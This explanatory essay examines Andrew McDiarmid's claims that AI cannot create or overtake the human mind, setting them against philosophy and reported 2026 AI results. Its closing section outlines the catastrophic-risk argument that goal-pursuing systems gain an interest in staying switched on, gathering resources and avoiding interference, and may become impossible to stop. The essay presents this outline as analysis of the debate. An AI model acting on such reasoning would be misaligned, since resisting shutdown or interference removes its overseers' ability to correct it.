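# Andrew McDiarmid's case against machine minds

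## Who is Andrew McDiarmid, and what does he claim about machine minds?

Andrew McDiarmid is a writer and podcast host at the Discovery Institute, a non-profit think tank in Seattle best known for promoting intelligent design. In a few articles since 2021, he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot create as people do and will not overtake the human mind. The dispute is old. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. Philosophers and engineers have disagreed ever since about what passing this test would prove. McDiarmid sides with those who see a difference in kind between people and machines. He writes for newspaper readers, keeps his articles well under a thousand words, and takes much of his technical case from other people.

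### A critic of screens

McDiarmid is the institute's Director of Podcasting and a Senior Fellow, according to the biography beneath Mind Matters' *Why AI Can't Create Like We Can*. He produces *ID The Future*, a podcast that argues for intelligent design, and contributes to Mind Matters, the institute's website on AI and the mind. He also hosts a show about Scottish music and culture; he grew up in Edinburgh, according to Point of View's guest profile, *Andrew McDiarmid*. According to Focus on the Family Canada's *Andrew McDiarmid*, he previously worked as a media relations specialist and as assistant to Stephen C. Meyer, who directs the institute's Center for Science and Culture.

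McDiarmid has a BA in English and creative writing and an MA in teaching, but no recorded training in computer science or philosophy. This background shows in his method, because he usually cites an author he trusts when a technical question comes up.

Most of McDiarmid's work is about subjects other than AI. His pieces in the Mind Matters archive up to early 2024 are mainly about smartphones, social media and the power of large technology companies. In a typical article, published in the *New York Post* at the end of 2022, he recommended sitting quietly and thinking, without a device. In this writing, he treated AI as another technology that tempts people to hand over something they ought to do themselves.

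Much of McDiarmid's case draws on Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian who wrote *The Technological Society* (1954). McDiarmid explained this debt in *Who Controls the Tech?*, a July 2022 Mind Matters interview. Ellul's central concept is "technique", which McDiarmid describes as the practical methods people apply to tasks. (Ellul's own definition is narrower and darker, covering methods that people arrive at by reason and that aim at absolute efficiency in every field.) McDiarmid says that before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen shaped their own methods, change came slowly and locally, and beauty counted as well as function. In his account, machines then replaced muscle, and efficiency became the measure of everything. He adds that "Big Tech" now controls technique, since a few companies govern how people find information, shop, amuse themselves and keep in touch.

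His remedy has three steps, which he calls renewing, resetting and releasing. A person first recovers an understanding of technology as human art and skill. In the second step, they ask why they are here and who or what is responsible for life, and only then review each gadget and subscription to see which ones serve their answers. The last step is to fill their time with relationships, learning and making things.

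McDiarmid is a Christian, and in the same interview he based the scheme on Psalm 139, where God knits the speaker together in the womb. He linked the Hebrew verb to weaving, and weaving to the root of the word "technology", and concluded that believers have "a God of technology" who made them able to make things. More than three years later, he used the same idea, that people create because someone created them, against AI.

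### The institute and its outlets

Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause, rather than an undirected process such as natural selection, best explains some features of life and the universe. The scientific community rejects it as science, and the US National Academy of Sciences has objected that it cannot be tested scientifically. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled that intelligent design is not science and that its supporters had not separated it from its creationist origins. The judge therefore found that the school board had violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion by bringing intelligent design into biology lessons.

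Being wrong about evolution would not make McDiarmid wrong about machines. His views on evolution are relevant because he makes design part of his case, writing that people are "uniquely designed among living things to satisfy a creative urge."

The institute conducts its work on AI through its Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes the Mind Matters website and podcast. The computer engineer Robert J. Marks, author of *Non-Computable You* (2022), directs the center. The Mind Matters and ID the Future podcasts share material. In ID the Future's *A Dose of Engineering Realism Over AI Hype*, McDiarmid introduced a Mind Matters conversation to his own listeners as coming from "our sister podcast".

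When it appeals to donors, the center promises to cover AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ from animals and machines in kind, not only in degree, and have a special moral worth. Mind Matters also uses the heading for pieces that have nothing to do with computers, including ones against granting a forest the copyright in a song, against playing down the gap between people and chimpanzees, and against the hope that extraterrestrial life would make humanity look ordinary. Its writers generally assume the difference in kind rather than treat it as an open question, but they leave some room for doubt. Marks, for example, has interviewed an AI researcher, Mappouras, who does not rule out machine creativity and wants a test that could recognise it.

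### Strong AI, and three other terms

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle defined "strong AI" as the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, rather than only imitate one. He had no objection to "weak AI", the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle argued against the strong claim with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that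 the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese.

Popular writers use "strong AI" more loosely, for AI that performs at a human level. In a podcast transcript from Mind Matters (2022), the logician Selmer Bringsjord also speaks of "strong AI sometimes called AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the wide range of tasks humans can, rather than one narrow task such as chess.

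A machine that matched people at every task anyone could set would have general intelligence, but Searle could still deny that it understood a word. Test results can therefore count against a prediction about what machines will be able to do without answering Searle's question of whether they understand. McDiarmid's claims about the future are mostly predictions that can be tested in this way.

Computation means carrying out an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a machine can follow. Marks builds his book on the point that computers only compute, so the dispute is over whether minds also only compute.

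### The articles

Three articles make up McDiarmid's writing on machine minds.

- **September 10, 2021, Newsmax.** *Isn't It Time for an Artificial Intelligence Reality Check?* (2021), republished by Mind Matters, is an attack on predictions of the singularity, a supposed future point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and takes over its own development. Most of it summarises *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by the computer scientist Erik J. Larson.
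- **May 19, 2022, Newsmax.** In *Will AI Overtake Humans?* (2022), also on Mind Matters, McDiarmid repeats that the singularity will not come and warns that people may surrender their thinking to machines anyway. Mind Matters ran the same text again in June 2023, with subheadings, as McDiarmid's *AI Could Take Us Over* (2023).
- **January 31, 2026, *Chicago Tribune*.** McDiarmid's *AI can't function without our creativity* is his fullest statement, and the only one of the three in which creativity is the main subject. Mind Matters republished it in March with small edits, as *Why AI Can't Create Like We Can*.

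McDiarmid almost certainly wrote the first. In the second he refers to what he "reported last year" about the singularity, and three sentences on the missing "bridge" between narrow AI and general intelligence appear in both nearly word for word. The 2021 article also has a passage on slow, local craftsmanship before the Industrial Revolution that closely resembles his account of Ellul in the 2022 interview. The article uses "strong AI" loosely, to mean human-level machines.

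The 2023 reprint still uses Alexa, Siri and satellite navigation as its examples and mentions no language model, although ChatGPT had come out the previous November. By 2026 McDiarmid was naming ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, and he granted that the output of such systems is "remarkable".

*McDiarmid* (2026), a notice Mind Matters posted on the morning the *Tribune* piece appeared, establishes the piece's date and original title. A February 2026 item on the Discovery Institute's own site, "Humans Create, AI Amalgamates", is probably the *Tribune* piece under another title, since McDiarmid calls AI's output "an amalgamation of data" in the *Tribune*.

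### The podcasts

McDiarmid mostly asks the questions in the podcasts. The most important episode for his views on AI is his conversation with Larson, which Mind Matters' *Hyping Artificial Intelligence Hinders Innovation* (2021) dates to December 2, 2021. McDiarmid opened by admitting that he had not yet finished Larson's book, according to the transcript, Mind Matters' *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021).

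Larson supplied the reasoning in that hour. He argued that AI has no method for abduction, the inference people use to guess at an explanation, and that common sense depends on it. He also said that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, did not understand what it was doing and would never write a novel. McDiarmid spoke more briefly and generally, saying that AI was "nowhere close" to the general intelligence that futurists promise and that nobody can reduce human beings to data points.

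McDiarmid also wanted to go further than his guest. Larson said he had no very strong views about the nature of the mind and had deliberately kept the subject out of his book so that computer scientists would engage with his argument. McDiarmid replied that keeping mind and machine separate was one of the first steps towards asking the right questions. But a sceptic would want him to show, among other things, that they are separate.

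McDiarmid discusses consciousness in other episodes. In February 2026 he hosted a two-part discussion, ID the Future's *Terminal Lucidity* (2026) and ID the Future's *Mind and Soul at the Threshold of Death* (2026), with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor and the psychologist Alexander Batthyány. Terminal lucidity is the sudden return of clear thought in people with severe dementia shortly before they die. The second episode begins with the question of whether the brain completely explains the mind, and Mind Matters' *Consciousness… a Computer or a Magnifying Glass?* (2026) reports the guests' further thoughts. McDiarmid had earlier interviewed Gary Habermas about near-death experiences.

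### What he claims, and on whose authority

| Claim | Who makes it, and how |
| --- | --- |
| AI cannot create; its apparent creativity is human imagination, recycled | McDiarmid argues this, using a contrast between freedom and necessity from the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev |
| The singularity will not happen, because no bridge leads from narrow AI to general intelligence | McDiarmid asserts this and cites Larson and the technology writer George Gilder; the reasons are Larson's |
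| The real danger is that people let AI do their thinking | McDiarmid argues this, from everyday examples and the film *WALL-E* |
| Human creativity has its source in a created world | McDiarmid asserts this, with an appeal to "complexity and engineering in living systems" that names no study |
| Language models do not understand what they write | Larson argued this as a guest |
| The brain may not fully explain the mind | Egnor and Batthyány discussed this as guests |

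Gilder co-founded the Discovery Institute, so he is not an independent source, but McDiarmid's 2022 article introduces him only as one of the most influential thinkers on technology and economics of the last 40 years.

McDiarmid should be held to the first and third claims, since he supplies the reasoning for them. The two are also quite independent. People could let machines do too much of their thinking whether or not the machines can create, and the warning would arguably be more urgent if AI were more capable than he supposes.

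McDiarmid gives no developed argument of his own about consciousness in any of the three articles, and the word does not appear in them. He comes closest in the *Tribune*, where he states flatly that AI "has no imagination". He also does not address Searle's question of whether the right program would be enough for a mind. Readers who want a case against strong AI in Searle's sense have to get it from McDiarmid's guests and colleagues, or build one from what he says about freedom.

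## Why does he say that AI cannot create?

In the *Tribune* article, McDiarmid grants that AI "sure looks and sounds" as if it can create, and then argues that it cannot. He does not number his steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. To create is to bring forth something that was not there before.
2. Only a free being can do this.
3. Without freedom there is only necessity, which merely rearranges what already exists.
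4. AI has no freedom, because its code, training data and prompts bind it.
5. Therefore AI cannot create.

The fifth step follows from the first four. McDiarmid separately claims that what people take for creativity in AI is really human imagination, which enters through the training data, the programming and the prompts. Evidence can count for or against this claim because it is about where the output comes from. The numbered argument depends much more on the meaning of "freedom", which McDiarmid takes from Berdyaev.

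### Freedom and necessity in Berdyaev

Nikolai Berdyaev (1874–1948) was a former Marxist who became a Christian philosopher and spent the second half of his career in exile, mostly in Paris. He wrote *The Meaning of the Creative Act* between 1912 and 1914 and published it in 1916 (Coates, 2019, *Deification and Creativity*). He saw himself as a prophetic rather than an academic thinker, and recalled that in this book normal argument seemed to dissolve into vision. McDiarmid therefore borrows a set of convictions from him, with little proof to support them.

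Berdyaev used "necessity" to mean the material world as people ordinarily experience it, where each state of things follows from the one before. In a passage reprinted in Poetic Outlaws' *The Meaning of the Creative Act*, he says this world allows only "the rearrangement of a given quantity of energy". He saw freedom as the power to add to that quantity. A free person brings about what he calls "absolute increase", which nothing in the existing world determines.

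Coates traces this freedom to Jakob Boehme, a seventeenth-century German mystic. Boehme taught that a groundless abyss, the *Ungrund*, came before the personal God, and Berdyaev placed the origin of human freedom there. On this view, free acts have no natural cause. McDiarmid's phrase "fathomless freedom" retains some of this doctrine without its theology.

McDiarmid leaves out how demanding Berdyaev's idea of creativity was. Berdyaev thought that art had so far produced only new values, not new being, and he called even the Symbolist poets, whom he admired, forerunners of a creative age still to come. Coates also finds in Berdyaev's book an almost palpable disgust for material existence, including marriage and family. McDiarmid's own examples of creativity are a reorganized room, a handwritten letter, an afternoon at the food bank and a home-cooked meal for the family. He keeps Berdyaev's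 contrast but applies it to a much gentler idea of creativity.

Berdyaev also wrote directly about machines in a 1933 essay, "Man and Machine", which McDiarmid does not use. Trimble explains in *Reading Nikolai Berdyaev's 'Man and Machine'* that Berdyaev feared people would become servants of technical progress, but insisted they could still choose to make machines serve goals beyond humanity itself. The essay would support McDiarmid's advice to be "boss over" AI better than it would support his claim about what AI can produce.

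### Rearranging and inheriting

A reorganized room is an awkward example of creation for someone who thinks rearranging is not creating, because the furniture is the same as before. A meal is awkward for the same reason, since the cook did not make the ingredients.

In a passage that Coates quotes, Berdyaev wrote that creation out of nothing requires "an absolute increment or gain which is not determined by anything else", but it can still use existing material. Coates takes this gain to be a change in the material from disorder to order or harmony. So the sofa can be old, as long as a free person adds an order that was not there before.

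This saves the example of the room, but if old material in a new order can count as creation, McDiarmid cannot dismiss a language model's poem on the ground that it recombines old text. He has to show that the new order did not come from a free source. His argument then depends entirely on freedom, and the phrase "merely rearranged" adds nothing to it.

His point that AI depends on people has a long history. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

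Turing replied to her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He asked who can be certain that their own original work did not just grow from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known principles. He thought a better variant of the objection was that a machine can never take people by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from what they have set up. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, and answered that the same would be true if a person or a book had surprised him.

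Turing's question about teaching is hard for McDiarmid to answer, because novelists also learn language from others and read other people's novels. Turing's point about surprise is less of a problem for his argument, since a program can also surprise people by going wrong.

The mathematician Tim Gowers made a similar distinction in 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can recur among points on a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Gowers observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself. Mathematicians treat each other's work the same way, citing the theorems they build on while still calling the new proof their own.

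Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, defined creativity without reference to freedom. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) she called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and described three ways of reaching one. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an existing style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and McDiarmid's home-cooked meal is usually new only to the cook.

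Boden counts much of what Berdyaev would call rearrangement as combinational creativity, so a machine could be creative by her definition but not by his. Her view does not rule out McDiarmid's claim, though, because she regarded whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question that performance alone would not settle.

### Does creating need freedom, and of what kind?

Even if creativity needs freedom, it does not follow that a determined process cannot create. Compatibilists, including David Hume in the eighteenth century and Daniel Dennett more recently, hold that an act determined by earlier causes can still be free, depending on how it comes about. A cook acts freely in this sense if she picks a dish because she likes it and would pick another if a guest had an allergy. Her tastes are her own, even though her upbringing may explain them completely.

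If compatibilists are right, McDiarmid cannot conclude that AI is not free just because its inputs bind it. He would have to show that an AI system has no reasons or values of its own and cannot respond to reasons in the right way. He might well succeed with present systems, but under compatibilism, whether an AI system is free depends on how that particular system works.

McDiarmid does not discuss compatibilism in the article. Following Berdyaev, he would probably answer that the cook's supposed freedom is really necessity, because earlier causes already contained everything that happens in the story. Many philosophers share that view, and Kant called compatibilism a "wretched subterfuge". But McDiarmid must then also prove that human beings have the stronger, uncaused kind of freedom, and he offers no evidence for this beyond Berdyaev's word and an appeal to design in nature.

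He also writes that AI is "necessity by definition". If he means it, no poem, theorem or invention could ever count against him, because anything a machine made would be a product of necessity. This is a strength if he is making a claim about persons. Nobody can refute Searle's argument about understanding by pointing to a better chatbot, either. But it is a weakness when McDiarmid goes on to say what AI can do, because a definition is no evidence that machines will fail to produce original work, and so gives an employer or a reader no reason to expect less of them.

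### How a language model produces text

McDiarmid writes that AI analyzes a request "letter by letter", using "conditional if-then protocols" and statistical prediction. Only the claim about prediction is correct.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. (This is one reason earlier chatbots often miscounted the letters in a word.) The model uses the sequence of tokens to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program then usually samples from these tokens, meaning it picks one at random but favors the likelier ones. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

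The calculation depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which nobody writes by hand. During training, the model predicts the next token in vast amounts of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. "If-then protocols" fairly describes the expert systems of the 1980s, for which programmers wrote out rules. A modern chatbot also includes ordinary code of that sort, but its knowledge of language is in the weights.

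Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. McDiarmid's phrase "trial-and-error practice" describes this quite well. But this process undermines his view that AI output is an amalgamation of data, since the scoring can reward a solution that is not in the training text.

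None of this refutes the argument from freedom. Learned weights belong to Berdyaev's world of necessity as much as hand-written rules do. Sampling does not make the machine free either, because even a truly random draw would not be a free choice. The correction matters for the claim that programmers and prompters supply the imagination, because no programmer put the answers in, and the people who train a model often cannot say how it reached a given answer.

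### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros that matter of a formula called the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros, the inputs at which the function equals zero, control how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks of the whole proof found no errors.

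Alpöge chose the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, where he describes working with Claude on a simplified "toy setting" in which two quite different ideas came together. He then guided the work to the right analogue for the real problem. The argument was modeled on a method by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a related result for function fields, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. Stepanov's method needs a function that vanishes many times at the same point. Mathematicians detect such repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate with whole numbers.

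Alpöge and Claude imitated the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain length of about the square root of X for a sum over the numbers up to X. He expected that line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved and released the proof before he had mastered the field around it.

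McDiarmid can cite considerable support for this view. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He stresses that Alpöge guided Claude over a period of months and that the pair relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalized mathematics that many people built over years. Quanta Magazine also judges that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which holds that AI may obscure the collective human labor behind a result but does not replace it, and McDiarmid says much the same about human imagination.

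But Alpöge's prompts cannot have supplied mathematics that he had not mastered. Some of the mathematics came from published work, as in any proof, but no published work contained this proof. It therefore meets McDiarmid's first requirement for a creative act, that something now exists that did not exist before. The proof was also surprising. Mowshowitz notes that a week earlier, forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035. Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof, but Alpöge describes the ideas in the toy setting as new. The work looks creative by Boden's definition, at least as a joint achievement. McDiarmid can still deny that Claude created anything, but only by saying that Claude was not free.

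An earlier result from 2026 is harder for him to attribute to human guidance. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Over a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. It raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line. Sumner contributed mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

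The result was modest, and the mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that these approaches offered no path to the hypothesis itself. But the result is the clearer case for asking where the imagination came from, because the person writing the prompts made none of the mathematical choices. The remaining human source is the training data, and human mathematicians also start from what others have published.

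### Where the models fall short

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can use the proof checker Lean to test whether a step is correct. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, where no such checker exists. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models.

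The next round, in November, covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

This is better evidence for McDiarmid than anything in his article. It fits his description of AI as a machine for recombining what it has taken in, and it comes from people who use these systems every day. But it is evidence of how good the models are now, and that has been changing quickly. Anthropic's best model scored 65% in October and 82% in November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. The 650 failed attempts on the zeta function, by contrast, suggest that whether a model stops at its first idea depends partly on the task and on how people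 set it to work.

A controlled experiment also had mixed results. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, by 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale, without knowing which ideas came from AI. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team tested how well the ideas worked in practice. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either a human expert or the model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

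Once people had carried out the ideas, the scores of the AI ideas fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and their earlier lead disappeared. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The study's design is still useful for judging claims like McDiarmid's, because reviewers who see only a proposal can mistake unfamiliar wording for a new idea.

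## Why does he think AI will not overtake the human mind?

In his 2022 Mind Matters article, McDiarmid describes a singularity after which machines would rule humanity "and eventually the entire universe". He tells readers to rest easy, "because it's not going to happen". He writes that no bridge leads from narrow AI to general intelligence, though futurists assume one does. He grants that AI is fast at carefully defined tasks, such as playing Go or predicting protein shapes, but thinks it "doesn't begin to threaten human minds". McDiarmid left the forecast unchanged in the 2023 reprint.

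For the reasons he refers readers to Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, and adds that they can "take George Gilder's word for it".

### Larson on three kinds of inference

Larson's book is about inference, the step from what someone already knows to a conclusion. He follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference and illustrated them with a bag of beans.

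- **Deduction** draws out what the premises already contain. If every bean in the bag is white and a handful came from the bag, the handful is white. The conclusion is certain, but it adds nothing new. Early AI programs relied mainly on deduction.
- **Induction** generalizes from examples. If handful after handful turns out white, probably the whole bag is white. Larson puts machine learning here, since it finds regularities in data.
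- **Abduction** guesses at an explanation. Someone who finds white beans on the table next to the bag supposes that they came from it. The guess may be wrong, and as a deduction it would be a fallacy, but doctors and detectives reason like this all the time.

Larson argues that general intelligence needs abduction, because even following a conversation means guessing what the speaker has in mind. He argues that neither deduction nor induction can replace it. Deduction cannot go beyond its premises, and induction only extends a pattern in the data, while a good explanation often brings in something that isn't in the data. Programmers did write "abductive" systems in the late twentieth century, but these chose from explanations that people had supplied, so they skipped the hard part of coming up with the explanations. Since AI has methods only for deduction and induction, Larson concludes that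 improving those methods will not lead to general intelligence.

Larson's conclusion is weaker than McDiarmid's. The myth in Larson's title is that human-level AI is inevitable, and he treated whether it is possible as an open scientific question. McDiarmid took the claim that "nobody knows how to build it" and concluded that "it's not going to happen".

The claim that AI has no method for abduction has also become less plausible. Larson used Winograd schemas as a test of common sense. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Kocijan and colleagues, in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), report that language models had scored above 90% on the test by 2019, although they did not think this settled the problem of common sense. A harder test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar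 games without instructions, so the player has to guess the rules and the goal and then check the guess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model.

Larson could reply that small games have tidy rules, or that the model is still doing induction on an enormous scale. But if induction on that scale produces good explanations, the difference between induction and abduction no longer matters for a forecast about AI.

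In *Gaming AI* (2020), a short book from the Discovery Institute's own press, Gilder argues that a game like Go is a closed world in which the pieces stand for nothing beyond themselves, whereas outside games a mind has to decide what symbols refer to. He therefore expects AI to change jobs and make workers more productive, but not to think. His examples of AI's success are Go, StarCraft II and poker, each played by a system built for that game. GPT-6 Astra is a single model that writes software, analyzes scientific data, fills in tax forms and operates a computer. Developers built it by training it on text about nearly everything and then on many kinds of task, rather than by joining narrow systems together.

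### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, and defines an AI agent's 50% horizon as the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and works out how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

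In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) found that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had been doubling roughly every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the horizon had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year.

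The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

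These tasks also have answers that a program can check. The models did worse on METR's newer tasks, which call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has few tasks of this kind, so nobody can say how fast the models are improving at them.

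The gap looks even wider inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of those everyday tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses. Even so, his numbers are a good reason to doubt that a 27-hour horizon means a model can take over three days of an ordinary job.

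The singularity also requires machines to take over their own development, and METR has looked for signs of this at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up is probably due to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Doubling the pace of progress is also far from building a machine that rules the universe. But it is the kind of early sign that believers in a singularity predicted, and McDiarmid's article gives no reason to expect the acceleration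 to stop.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment for *Nature*, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argue that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people credit one another with general intelligence based on what they say and do, and that AI should face the same standard. No human is good at everything, so in their view a machine does not have to be either. Johnson, writing for their university, connects the argument to Turing's test, which the four scholars believe AI has passed.

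Developers train language models to produce humanlike text, so humanlike answers are weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. The Australian academics Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so beating individuals at tasks is not the same as surpassing it. None of the models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which is hard to reconcile with human-level ability in any demanding sense.

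McDiarmid could accept all these objections and still be wrong about the future, because today's prominent sceptics mostly argue about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many in the field. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself.

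### Having a mind and being dangerous

"Overtaking the human mind" can mean that a machine comes to have a mind, or that it outperforms people and perhaps harms them. McDiarmid conflated the two in 2022 when he went from Gilder's view that AI cannot think to the reassurance that it is no threat.

McDiarmid wrote directly about consciousness in Mind Matters' *Skynet Goes Live* (2026), which first ran in the *Daily Wire*. The biologist Richard Dawkins had spent about three days talking with Claude and said he was open to the possibility that AI is conscious. McDiarmid compares him with the users of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA matched keywords to scripted replies. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could confide in it. McDiarmid concludes that people attribute minds to machines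 far too easily, and that AI can simulate consciousness or romance, but "simulations, while powerful, are still only simulations".

This is a fair warning about consciousness. Searle made a similar point when he wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. But McDiarmid also says AI merely simulates intelligence, and there the point is much weaker. A simulated proof in which every step is correct is a proof, and computers have checked every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026. McDiarmid also concedes in this article that AI is getting better "every month" and that "the sky is the limit" for what it can simulate, which makes his confidence in 2022 harder to understand.

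Larson connects consciousness with danger explicitly. In a 2024 interview, excerpted in Mind Matters' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won't Happen*, he said that people who worry about superintelligence assume "once you get smart enough, you also become alive". No one can beat a calculator at arithmetic, he pointed out, and it has no feelings about how people treat it. He would "bet the farm" that machines will not develop motivations of their own, and he fears human attackers who use AI against markets or the power grid. He also called the past decade one of the least innovative in a long time, full of "tweaks to neural networks". By then he had also given up his earlier reticence about the mind: he traced belief in the singularity to the premise that people are machines, and recommended dropping it. (McDiarmid, for his part, ends his *Daily Wire* article by calling the brain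 "the most amazing computer in the universe".)

Most arguments for catastrophic risk do not depend on machines being alive. In outline, they go like this:

1. Developers build systems that pursue goals, in the thin sense that the systems choose actions likely to bring about some result. A chess program has a goal in this sense, and it feels nothing.
2. For almost any goal, it helps to stay switched on, to gain resources and to avoid interference.
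3. Training may give a system a goal that differs somewhat from what its developers wanted.
4. If such a system is capable enough, people may be unable to stop it.

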